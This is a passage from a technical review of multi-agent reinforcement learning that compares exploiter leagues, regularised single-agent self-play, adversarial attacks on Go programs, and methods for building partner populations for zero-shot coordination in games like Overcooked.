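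The new method was tested in For Honor, a sword-fighting game, with one main agent, one main exploiter, two GPUs and no human data. An exploiter counted as finished when it beat the current main agent in 85% of duels. In 24 hours, the new method produced 11 finished exploiters in each of three runs, while no run of the alternatives produced more than 9. Over 100 hours, it produced 16, compared with 13 for ordinary exploiters.

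The effect on the main agents was larger. In 1,000 duels per pairing, the main agent trained with the new exploiters won 80% against the one trained with ordinary exploiters and 66% against one whose exploiters earned a simple bonus for landing hits. However, the agent trained with the bonus exploiters also beat the one trained with ordinary exploiters 76% of the time, so a hand-written reward captured much of the benefit. Bairamian and colleagues took the best of three runs for each method and tested the agents only against one another, so 80% may overstate the typical gain.

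For Honor has 36 possible actions, and the first main agent had already learned to beat the game's scripted fighters. Human demonstrations matter less in a game where an exploiter can find a winning attack by trial and error in a couple of hours.

### Later leagues

*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, includes a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side, the same proportions AlphaStar used for each race. This league trains eight agents in total, while fictitious self-play trains two.

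*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains only one agent and keeps the specialists fixed. The agent draws 75% of its opponents from its own checkpoints, which eventually number about 55, and the rest from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these policies learned to drive the fastest lap without regard to opponents, which makes them aggressive and prone to risk. The other 16 are snapshots of four agents at different stages of training. Building the pool therefore required training at most eight agents, and researchers can reuse it for every later experiment, but its members never adapt to the learner's new weaknesses.

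*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker system, keeps its league at a fixed size. A new checkpoint replaces the lowest-rated member only if its own rating is higher. This limits the number of evaluation games but, like copying in population-based training, it can remove the only player that punishes a particular mistake. The system also trains against a wider set of old checkpoints and some deliberately flawed hand-made players, which should reduce that risk. It needs bad players as well as good ones because it is meant to learn to exploit weak opponents.

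Checkpoints can also crowd out the other opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents for a card game in runs of 1.25 million games, with prioritised selection from a pool of fixed opponents and the agent's own checkpoints. In one training recipe, the only fixed opponent was a bot that played at random, and its share fell below half of all games after about 3% of training. In the two runs where fixed opponents stayed in the majority, they made up nearly 60% of games at the end. A league can therefore include specialised opponents but rarely use them, so the share of games they play is worth reporting.

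### What the league left exploitable

As AlphaStar's training went on, its main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, and the main agents also improved against 17 strategies held out of training. Han and colleagues think the decline suggests that the main exploiters were wasting compute, because an agent restarted from human imitation could no longer catch up in the time allowed. Both could be true. If an exploiter fails after a day of training, the main agent has no weakness that is easy to find when starting from human imitation, but a longer search might still find one.

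In games against people, the final AlphaStar agents rated above 99.8% of ranked players, but they still lost 29 of their last 90 games. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. Testers found the weakness in the Capture the Flag agents by playing them repeatedly.

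AlphaStar may have been weak at multitasking and narrow in its strategies. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on AlphaStar, said that it didn't always notice everything when he did several things at once. The one player who beat TStarBot-X also called that agent poor at multitasking. Han and colleagues found that in AlphaStar's published games, its Zerg agent used only four types of fighting unit against other Zerg players. The league's training included a much wider range of strategies, but the agent it produced didn't play them.

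## The case for one agent trained for longer

Three-quarters of the TPU time in AlphaStar's league went to training exploiters. A researcher could instead give all of it to one main agent, which would probably still meet plenty of variety. An agent that chooses randomly between two actions at ten points in a game can play 1,024 different sequences, so it can serve as many different opponents. It also changes as it trains, so over a long run it faces thousands of versions of itself, and old checkpoints can add to the variety. It learns the basics only once, whereas a population method that starts every new agent from scratch repeats that training each time.

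The argument fails if the agent stops randomising or keeps cycling through the same few strategies, and plain self-play is prone to both. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises the agent for moving too far from a reference policy.

### How regularisation stops the circling

In magnetic mirror descent, a method that Rudolph and colleagues take as their model, each new policy maximises

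average score − α × KL(new policy, reference policy) − (1/η) × KL(new policy, current policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number α sets how strongly the agent is pulled towards the reference policy, and η sets how large a step the agent can take. If the reference policy chooses every action equally often, the pull acts much like an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for being unpredictable.

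With that reference policy, the update for rock-paper-scissors has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ [old probability × exp(η × average score of the move)]^(1/(1 + αη))

Suppose an agent in self-play chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a copy of itself, rock has an average payoff of 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. The table shows one update with η = 1.

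| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| After, with no pull (α = 0) | 49.2% | 31.6% | 19.2% | 0.30 |
| After, with a pull (α = 1) | 41.2% | 33.0% | 25.7% | 0.16 |

Both updates shift the agent from rock towards paper. Without the pull, the agent also drops scissors too fast and becomes easier to exploit. Repeating that update makes the policy more lopsided with each cycle through the moves, until it plays one move almost all the time before switching to the next. With the pull, exploitability falls below 0.01 after six updates.

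An agent that takes smaller steps can settle with a weaker pull. Near the equal mixture, α must be above about 0.155 when η = 1, but 0.017 is enough when η = 0.1. A weaker pull is useful because the equilibrium of most games isn't an equal mixture. If rock's win over scissors counted double, for example, the equilibrium would be to play paper half the time, but with α = 1 the update would settle on playing it 39% of the time. A common solution is to begin with large steps and a strong pull, then reduce both during training.

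The reference can also be an earlier policy or a running average of recent ones. When an agent's policy moves in a circle, the average of its recent policies is closer to the centre than its current policy is, so pulling the agent towards that average moves it inwards.

### Seven algorithms with the same tuning budget

An exact update in a three-move game is very different from training a neural network, so Rudolph and colleagues tested whether the idea still works with networks. They compared seven algorithms on five games. One was a version of Liar's Dice, and the other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Hiding the moves makes these games much larger than they sound, with between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart.

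Three of the algorithms train a single agent by regularised self-play: magnetic mirror descent, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and PPG, a relative of PPO. PPO, one of the most widely used algorithms in reinforcement learning, raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. The other four algorithms are PSRO; NFSP, a neural version of fictitious play; ESCHER, which adds up how much better each unchosen action would have done; and R-NaD, a more specialised form of regularised self-play.

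Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings of every algorithm on each game, with three runs of 10 million steps per setting. They then ran each of the best five settings ten more times from new random starts. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs together took over 345,000 processor-hours. The final runs are important because the setting that scores best out of 50 does so partly by luck.

PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent did best overall and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in three of the games, and in one version of Hex, with some settings, it found an equilibrium from some random starts but not others. ESCHER wasn't competitive in any game. Direct matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

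This is the best evidence that a single agent can match a population, because the study measures exact exploitability and gives every method the same number of steps and amount of tuning. It may also explain why earlier papers reported that PPO did badly in such games. Good results required more entropy than researchers normally use when an agent trains alone, so the earlier experiments may not have included suitable settings.

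The comparison may still be biased toward the simpler methods. Rudolph and colleagues started the entropy setting for all three of these from a value that had already worked for magnetic mirror descent, while the other algorithms mostly started from the defaults in existing code. The limit of 10 million steps also puts PSRO at a disadvantage. If PSRO made ten passes and trained a separate best response for each player, each response would get at most 500,000 steps. In preliminary tests, all the algorithms seemed to keep improving beyond 10 million steps, so the ranking might change with more training. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only the original PSRO, not its dozens of later variants, and four of their five games are very similar.

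### Weaknesses in the standard recipe

Follow-up papers from 2026 found several ways in which regularised PPO wastes training. One is that a pull towards choosing all actions equally also pulls the agent towards terrible actions. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making small games harder to play. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the agent had to walk across a grid to the square for its chosen move, and it forfeited if it ran out of time. Most random walks end in a forfeit, so the agent kept forfeiting while the pull was strong. After the pull weakened, it could no longer keep the agent mixing its moves.

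Maidment and colleagues instead pulled the agent towards a running average of its own network weights. Once the agent stops forfeiting, the average soon does too, but it still reflects the different moves the agent has recently played. In the grid game, this version converged within 2 million steps, while the standard version learned almost nothing for about 7 million. The two did equally well at rock-paper-scissors, which has no bad actions to avoid, so the benefit depends on the game.

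Another problem is noise in the estimates of how good each action is. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and the first player wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Against an opponent who picks at random, showing heads is worth exactly 0, but PPO's usual estimate can depend on what the opponent happened to pick, so it comes out as +1 or −1. This noise tends to fade when an agent trains alone, as its policy becomes more predictable, but it persists in games with hidden information because good players have to keep randomising.

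Fan and Farina replace the estimate with one that averages over the actions players might take next. The new estimate relies on an extra network that sees the hidden information during training but is not used by the finished agent. In mid-sized games, their method lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of PPO and similar methods.

Long games pose a different problem, because an agent may never reach the interesting decisions by chance. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training games from positions recorded in earlier play. The recorded players need to be competent at the game's mechanics, but not good at strategy. With a fixed budget, this let regularised self-play solve games much harder to explore.

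Starting games partway through can also mislead the agent about hidden information. Suppose the recorded poker players reached a certain bet only with strong cards. An agent that starts from those positions will learn to treat the bet as a sign of strength, even if its real opponents bluff. Lanier and colleagues reduce this bias by telling the network which games began from a recording, and evaluating it as though every game had begun normally.

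All three repairs improve the training of one agent without adding a second. But Lanier and colleagues' method gets its variety from outside self-play, which suggests that self-play alone doesn't always produce enough variety.

### Large systems without a league

OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman level in the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, kept old opponents but had no exploiters. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that it learned with PPO and without human demonstrations, playing against both its current version and adaptively selected past versions. It also received frequent hand-designed rewards, so self-play wasn't its only source of guidance.

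DeepNash, which DeepMind built for the board game Stratego, relied on regularisation through a neural version of R-NaD, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and bluffing is essential. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this ranking overstates DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program that always used the same policy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including most of its games against the highest-ranked players who tried it. Sokota and colleagues estimate that repeating its training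 at 2025 prices would cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

Their own system, Ataraxos, cost less than $8,000 to train and is much stronger. It started from random play and learned by regularised self-play on 16 H100 GPUs for a week. A second network, trained on four GPUs for four days, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces so that Ataraxos can search ahead before each move. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom a veteran of the world championships calls the best Stratego player ever.

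The match was also a better test of robustness than most games against people. Niemeijer had three weeks, knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, and earned money for each win or draw. Unlike the testers who beat the Capture the Flag agents, he found no weakness he could exploit repeatedly, although he played only 20 games, far fewer than an exploiter agent would play in training.

Ataraxos used about one-thirtieth as many training games as DeepNash, so faster hardware explains only part of the saving. Much depended on reducing the regularisation and the step size at the right pace. Reducing the regularisation too quickly gave rapid early gains, but the agent then stopped randomising, could learn little more, and was often easy to exploit. More training might not have helped such an agent, so the case for training one agent for longer depends on keeping its policy varied enough for it to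 continue learning.

Ataraxos's search shows another risk of relying on one agent. To evaluate a move, it plays out possible continuations with the agent's own network controlling both sides. The network was rated 2,095 alone and 2,218 with search. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the network's policy, the rating with search fell to 1,733. The search had become too good at exploiting quirks of the agent's own play, which other opponents didn't share.

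Straka and colleagues went further and removed past opponents as well. They trained an agent only against the current version of itself to play Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand territory under a fog of war. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22–1 against a rival program trained with human games, hand-designed rewards and a population of three models. These results don't isolate the effect of dropping the population, because the two programs also differed in their networks and amount of training.

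A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence that longer training can replace outside help. Straka and colleagues trained four agents with extra, hand-designed rewards and four without. The agents with the extra rewards led by an average of 150 rating points after 24 hours and 90 after 48 hours.

The Generals.io agent also made use of its past versions without playing against them. Like Ataraxos's developers, Straka and colleagues kept a running average of the network's weights, covering roughly the last thousand updates, and they used this averaged network for the games against people. From 4,000 updates onwards, it beat the latest version at every point they tested in three large runs, by a mean of 65 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. They suggest that averaging preserves ways of handling opponents that the latest version no longer meets, though it may only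 smooth out abrupt changes between updates.

### Many drivers in one network

Self-play can also produce a wide range of behaviour if the agent is told how to behave. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated driver this way in a system called Gigaflow. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated town, all controlled by the same small network. For each road user, the network was given a randomly chosen vehicle type and a random set of reward weights, which determined how much things like comfort or red lights counted. Some drove cautiously, and a few would drive against the traffic. No driver could see another's settings, so the network had to learn to cope with all of them.

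The road users drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000. Trained without any human driving data, the network beat the best specialised systems on three established benchmarks. On one of them it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the network's fault.

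Some of its skills appeared only after very long training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 1 billion steps, the cars avoided one another, but only those on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars in the left lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion every car did so reliably. A harder junction, where three streams of traffic merged without lights, took a trillion steps. Dividing that trillion equally among 100 separate networks would have given each one 10 billion steps, too few to learn to merge reliably even in the first test.

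Gigaflow is strong evidence for training one network for longer, but not for training with less variety. It trained a single network on drivers that were deliberately given different settings, which avoided training a separate network for each. It doesn't report how a driver with fixed settings would have performed after the same number of training steps.

Driving also differs from Stratego in that road users mostly want to avoid the same accidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play come from zero-sum games, and that driving probably isn't one. Agents that train only with one another may develop habits that people don't share, which *SPACeR* (2025) identifies as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads. The same problem arises with unfamiliar partners in cooperative games. Gigaflow's results may also be hard to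 reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes models that were trained with the same broad approach but didn't reach Gigaflow's performance.

### Opponents trained to beat one agent

An agent can beat every human player and still lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The clearest example is KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that were trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and won over 97% of their games against it, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be superhuman. The attackers are weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat them. They beat KataGo by steering the game towards positions it misjudges, typically ones where a group of stones forms a ring. Human experts can use the same method to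 beat several other Go programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs, then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

| Repair | Result against a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Add hand-made examples of the weakness to self-play | Lost 91% of games to an attacker that used 6% as much compute as the program |
| Train against a new attacker in each of nine rounds | Lost 81% of games to an attacker that used less than 5% as much |
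| Replace the type of neural network | Lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the original attacker |

These percentages apply to different amounts of search, so we can't use them to rank the repairs. The repairs made some attacks harder. When the program trained over nine rounds searched eight times as far, the attacker that had won 81% of games won only 4%. But another attacker, which used 26% as much compute as the program, still won 42% of games at a much higher level of search.

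Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because a different type of network had it too. If an agent only plays an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way, it may never have a reason to explore the positions they both misjudge. Training longer doesn't help if neither agent ever reaches those positions. Regularisation in games with hidden information addresses a different problem, which is how often to choose each action in situations the agent does encounter. Ataraxos could therefore have a similar blind spot. It was tested against people and existing bots, not agents trained to beat it.

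The failure of the nine-round repair also counts against training specialised opponents. Its attackers did the same job as AlphaStar's exploiters. The final program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds but lost to new ones that used variations of the same idea. Producing the attackers also took 18 times as much compute as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and they suggest trying PSRO or DeepNash's method, but tested neither.

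An earlier chess experiment seems to support training one agent for longer. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, then trained attackers against its checkpoints. An attacker learned to beat the checkpoint saved after 50,000 training batches, but attackers failed against those saved after 100,000 or more. Three repeats gave similar results.

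The longer-trained agents may have had fewer weaknesses, or the attackers may have failed to find them. Timbers and colleagues favour the second explanation. An attacker that starts with random play and never wins gets no signal about which moves brought it closer to winning. The chess agents probably still had weaknesses, since even with search they couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

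In Go, the same method beat a much stronger agent at every level of search that Timbers and colleagues tried, although it took longer when the agent searched more. That attack is less impressive than the later ones on KataGo because it exploited how the agent handled the scoring rules at the end of the game. Tseng and colleagues avoided the missing signal by starting some of their attackers from one that could already beat KataGo when KataGo barely searched ahead. Nobody can tell whether the chess agents became robust after 100,000 batches without giving their attackers a similar head start.

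## The case for a few well-chosen partners in cooperative games

In cooperative games, longer self-play can make an agent better with its own copies but no better with anyone else. Suppose two agents each choose one of four landmarks without seeing the other's choice. They score 2 points if they choose the same one and 0 if they don't. An untrained agent picks at random and averages 0.5 with a copy of itself. Through self-play, it gradually learns to favour one landmark, but which one depends on the random start.

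| Chance of choosing the favourite landmark | Average score with a copy | Average score with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (untrained) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Two copies of an agent share a favourite landmark, so training raises their score from 0.5 to 2. An agent from another run is equally likely to favour any of the four, so the average score with strangers stays at 0.5 however long the agents train. Self-play can even steer an agent away from a good choice. If there were a fifth landmark worth 1.8 points, it would be the only distinctive one, and two strangers could reasonably expect to meet there. But an agent in self-play learns to avoid it, because it can earn 2 with its copy at one of the other landmarks.

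The same problem arises in Overcooked. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes self-play agents that use only one of the kitchen's pots. If a human partner starts filling the others, the agent stands idle, waiting for soup from its usual pot.

Zero-shot coordination is the ability to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner without further learning. The agent can still react to what it sees during the game. For example, if two agents can see each other walk towards the landmarks, one can follow the other. An agent has to watch its partner during training if its partners go to different places, but not if they all go west. A population therefore helps by containing different conventions, and ten partners that all go west are no more useful than one.

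### Building a population of partners

Fictitious Co-Play trains partners from different random starts, relying on chance to produce different conventions, and keeps some of their earlier checkpoints. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, people scored higher in Overcooked with the final agent, which had trained with these partners, than with agents trained by self-play, together in a population, or with a model of human play. They also preferred it as a partner. Removing the earlier checkpoints made the final agent worse with unfamiliar partners, which suggests that practice with less skilled partners helped.

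A later comparison found no such benefit. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained some final agents with four self-play partners, and others with the same kind of partners plus two earlier checkpoints of each. In four games, adding the checkpoints made little difference to average scores with unfamiliar partners, relative to the variation between runs. They attribute this to checkpoints following the same conventions as the finished partners, only less skilfully.

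In their rendezvous game, a moving version of the landmark example, four self-play partners covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, and in one of five sets, all four partners usually went west. Four random picks would cover 2.7 on average, so the partners were about as varied as chance would make them, although Teiletche and colleagues describe the result as collapse. Covering all four landmarks by chance takes 8.3 runs on average, about twice as many as with a method that deliberately makes each partner different. The advantage of choosing partners deliberately is much greater for rare conventions. A convention that self-play finds in 2% of runs takes 50 runs on average to appear.

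In Overcooked, the 20 self-play partners were much less varied than would be expected by chance. Fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of the subtasks they completed, and none of the partners delivered more than a negligible number of soups. The final agents trained with these partners learned to collect dishes and serve but never put an onion in a pot, so they were useless to a partner that did the serving.

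Other methods reward partners for being different from one another. Trajectory diversity rewards them for producing different sequences of play. Zhao and colleagues' maximum-entropy method rewards them for making the population's average policy unpredictable. The computation needed for this bonus grows with the number of partners rather than the number of pairs. Zhao and colleagues also make the final agent practise more with difficult partners. In the standard form of their rule, with four partners, the final agent would play 40% of its games with the most difficult one and 30%, 20% and 10% with the others, in order of difficulty.

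The entropy bonus can also reward partners for acting randomly, because randomness and specialisation both raise population entropy. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, raising the weight of the bonus from 0 to 0.04 increased the population's entropy from 0.988 to 1.791. Overcooked has six actions, so the highest possible value is the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.792. At a weight of 0.04, the population as a whole therefore chose every action almost equally often.

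BRDiv and CoMeDi look for incompatible conventions directly by rewarding high scores in matched pairs and low scores in mismatched ones. CoMeDi adds partners one at a time and uses mixed play to discourage each new agent from deliberately failing with existing partners. The new agent starts some episodes with an existing partner, which CoMeDi replaces with a copy of the new agent at a random moment. Only the reward after the switch counts, so a new agent that leaves the kitchen in a bad state before the switch has to continue from that state with its copy.

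Choosing partners this carefully limits how many a researcher can use. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Fictitious Co-Play used roughly 110 partners, counting checkpoints. CoMeDi used at most 10 because its compute grows quadratically with the number of partners, and BRDiv used 3 or 4 because larger populations degenerated. Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were particularly strong among the existing methods, while BRDiv did worse. A small set of incompatible partners can therefore be less useful than a large set produced by chance.

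### How few partners can be enough

PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from a description of the game. A language model writes about twice as many descriptions of possible partners as the researchers need, then merges them into a smaller set of good ones. In Overcooked, one partner might specialise in taking onions to the pot. The model then writes each partner as a short Python program. A second model checks whether the program plays as described, and a third suggests corrections, for up to five attempts. Writing a program took about 8 seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes to train a partner by reinforcement learning on a reward that the language model had written.

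The programs don't always behave as described. In starting positions not used during correction, the best attempts matched the intended behaviour in 66% of episodes, averaged over four games, compared with 43% for partners trained on written rewards. Final agents trained with the programs also scored higher in all four games.

Teiletche and colleagues tested how many partners the final agent needs in one large Overcooked kitchen, giving the agent the same amount of training each time. They filled its eight-slot partner pool with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 distinct partners, repeating partners when there were fewer than eight. They generated five new populations of each size and trained one final agent with each, so the results include variation between populations.

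The final agents then played with four hand-written test partners that the language model had never seen. With one or two distinct training partners, every final agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the score with the worst test partner was higher, averaging up to 39. Adding a fourth training partner raised the average score across all test partners by 34%, and adding more made little difference.

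This experiment is strong evidence that distinct partners matter, because a larger population didn't give the final agent any extra training. It doesn't show whether to train more partners or train each for longer, because PopGen's partners are programs that need no training.

The measured diversity of the pool rose from 0 with one partner to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. Teiletche and colleagues conclude that the first few partners cover most of what a partner can do in this game. But they measure diversity as the average distance between the descriptions, which is lower when the pool has many duplicates. If every two distinct partners were 0.6 apart and the average included all eight slots, the measured diversity would be 0.34 with two distinct partners, 0.51 with four and 0.60 with eight. The increase would slow down even if every new partner were as different as the first few. The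 scores in the game are better evidence that four partners were enough.

Even those scores may reflect the design of the test more than the demands of Overcooked. Two of the four test partners only prepare soup and the other two only serve it, so the final agent mostly needs to work out which half of the job is left. People can change roles, split a task unevenly or make mistakes, so three or four training partners may not prepare an agent to play with people. Teiletche and colleagues didn't test PopGen with people.

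They also compared PopGen with other methods, using four training partners for every method except Fictitious Co-Play, which had 12 including checkpoints. PopGen had the highest average in all four games and did best with 14 of the 16 test partners. The Overcooked scores were less clear-cut:

| Test partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play partners | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
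| Only loads the pot | 36 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Loads and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 242 | 150 | 113 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 121 | 86 | 63 | 41 | 34 |

One test partner accounts for 70% of PopGen's total, and CoMeDi did more than twice as well as PopGen with both partners that serve. PopGen's lead over self-play and Fictitious Co-Play is also weak evidence about those methods in general, because the self-play partners hardly ever delivered soup. In the original Fictitious Co-Play experiments, the final agent delivered about ten dishes per game on average. Since PopGen's training partners and the test partners were all short programs, PopGen may have had an advantage that it wouldn't have with people or trained networks.

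### When the most varied partners were the worst

A study by Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict PopGen. They used quality-diversity search, which looks for good solutions of many different kinds. The search sorted Overcooked teams into a grid of 1,000 cells by how many onions and dishes they picked up and how many ingredients they put in the pot. It tested 25,000 candidates, trying to fill each cell with the highest-scoring team of that kind.

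Hedayatian and colleagues compared this population with four existing ones of 36 agents each. Three came from Fictitious Co-Play, trajectory diversity and the maximum-entropy method. The fourth came from HSP, which trains each agent with randomly chosen rewards for different subtasks. They trained a final agent with each population for 50 million steps, with three runs per population. The table gives averages over six kitchens.

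| Population | Spread of subtasks | Variation in skill | Loss after swapping partners | Score with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Trajectory diversity | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality-diversity search | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity population had the widest spread of subtasks but produced the worst final agent, with less than half of HSP's score. Across the five populations, the rank correlation with the final agent's score was −0.4 for the spread of subtasks, −0.4 for a measure combining that spread with each team's score, and 0.3 for variation in skill. None of these diversity measures predicted well which population would work best.

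A different kind of measure did better. Hedayatian and colleagues had the final agent play half an episode with one training partner and half with another, and calculated how much it lost compared with keeping the same partner. An agent that has worked out how its partner behaves should do worse when the partner changes. This loss had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the score. However, with only five populations, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance about 12% of the time, and the correlation falls to 0.4 without the quality-diversity population. The more informative result is that the agent trained with that population lost nothing when its partner changed, which suggests it had learned to play the same way with everyone.

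The studies don't directly contradict each other, because PopGen changes the number of partners made by one method, while Hedayatian and colleagues compare different methods. PopGen also selects descriptions that are realistic, relevant and specific as well as different, whereas the quality-diversity search selects only for a high score within each cell. Such varied partners might be poor training partners for several reasons.

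### Partners that can't or won't cooperate

The best team in a cell can still be a bad team. A standard soup takes three onions, but three of the ten ingredient divisions are for teams that put fewer than three ingredients in the pot. If the count includes both players, those teams can't make a single soup. The population's low variation in skill doesn't show that its members are good, since they could all be equally bad.

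A partner may also be able to cooperate but refuse to. Wang and colleagues use the term "sabotage" for training that encourages this, and they designed their method, ROTATE, to avoid it. ROTATE generates each new partner to expose the current agent's weaknesses, then trains the agent with all the partners generated so far. The new partner's reward depends on cooperative regret, which is the gap between the agent's score with that partner and the score a best response would get with it.

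Suppose a partner scores 10 with its best response but 0 with the agent. It might be using an unfamiliar convention that the agent could learn, or it might stop cooperating whenever it detects an unfamiliar agent, which leaves nothing to learn. The regret is 10 in both cases. ROTATE therefore also measures regret from situations that the partner and agent reach partway through a game. From there, a best response might still score 6 with the first partner, but no agent can score anything with the second. The second partner's regret from those situations is 0, so it gets no reward for having stopped cooperating. ROTATE also gives partners extra reward for doing well with their best response from the situations they reach in training.

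To test this, Wang and colleagues made a five-step game in which either player can end the game at any time, for a score of −1. When they measured regret only from the start of the game, the last partner generated was almost certain to end the game in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partner almost never ended it. BRDiv's objective resembles regret measured from the start, which may partly explain why its partners were less useful than Fictitious Co-Play's.

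Making partners more cooperative doesn't always help, though. When Wang and colleagues increased the extra reward for playing well with a best response, the agent scored higher with its training partners. In Counter Circuit, however, its score with unfamiliar partners was highest at a middle setting, because an agent learns little from a partner that is easy to play with. In a foraging game, scores with unfamiliar partners kept improving as the reward increased.

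ROTATE had the highest average on five of six tasks. The exception was a kitchen in which each player has everything needed to work alone. There, the best final agent had trained with partners that tried to minimise the team's score, presumably because it learned not to rely on them.

A partner can be competent by this standard without doing every job. One of PopGen's partners might only carry onions, but the pair can still deliver soup if the final agent does the rest. If many of the quality-diversity partners made it impossible to deliver soup, that would explain why their variety didn't help. Hedayatian and colleagues could test this by removing every partner whose best response scores poorly, then training a new final agent for the same number of steps.

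### Partners that resemble the test partners

Final agents often do best when their training partners resemble the test partners. In Hedayatian and colleagues' comparison, HSP had the highest score, and the test partners came from a process much like HSP's. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with test partners trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, much like its own training partners. But resemblance isn't always enough. BRDiv did poorly even though it produced some of the test partners.

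*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) gives a cleaner test because it keeps the number of partners at 45 and changes only how they are produced. In its game, two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Some training partners had reaction delays and limited perception, based on measurements of people. The others came from Fictitious Co-Play, which used three checkpoints from each of 15 runs, or from population-based training. The researchers also trained pairs of agents jointly, without a population. They then tested ten final agents per method with new partners of every kind.

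| Training method | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like limits | 203 | 267 |
| Population-based training | 278 | 243 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280 | 233 |
| Joint training | 243 | 223 |

Only the agents trained with human-like partners did better with other kinds of partner, mostly because every agent found human-like partners the hardest to play with. If those partners are left out, Fictitious Co-Play averaged about 258 with the other unfamiliar kinds, and its loss shrinks from 48 points to 22. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on the same unfamiliar partners, they found no clear difference between training with human-like partners, population-based training and Fictitious Co-Play. The source of the partners therefore mattered less than the table suggests when the number of partners was fixed.

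It could matter more with people. In solo play, the agents with human-like limits behaved more like 20 human players than unrestricted agents did, although they were still easy to tell apart from people. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with the final agents, partly to learn whether tests with artificial partners predict results with humans. Until someone shows that they do, a high score with a particular set of artificial partners is weak evidence that an agent is ready for human ones.

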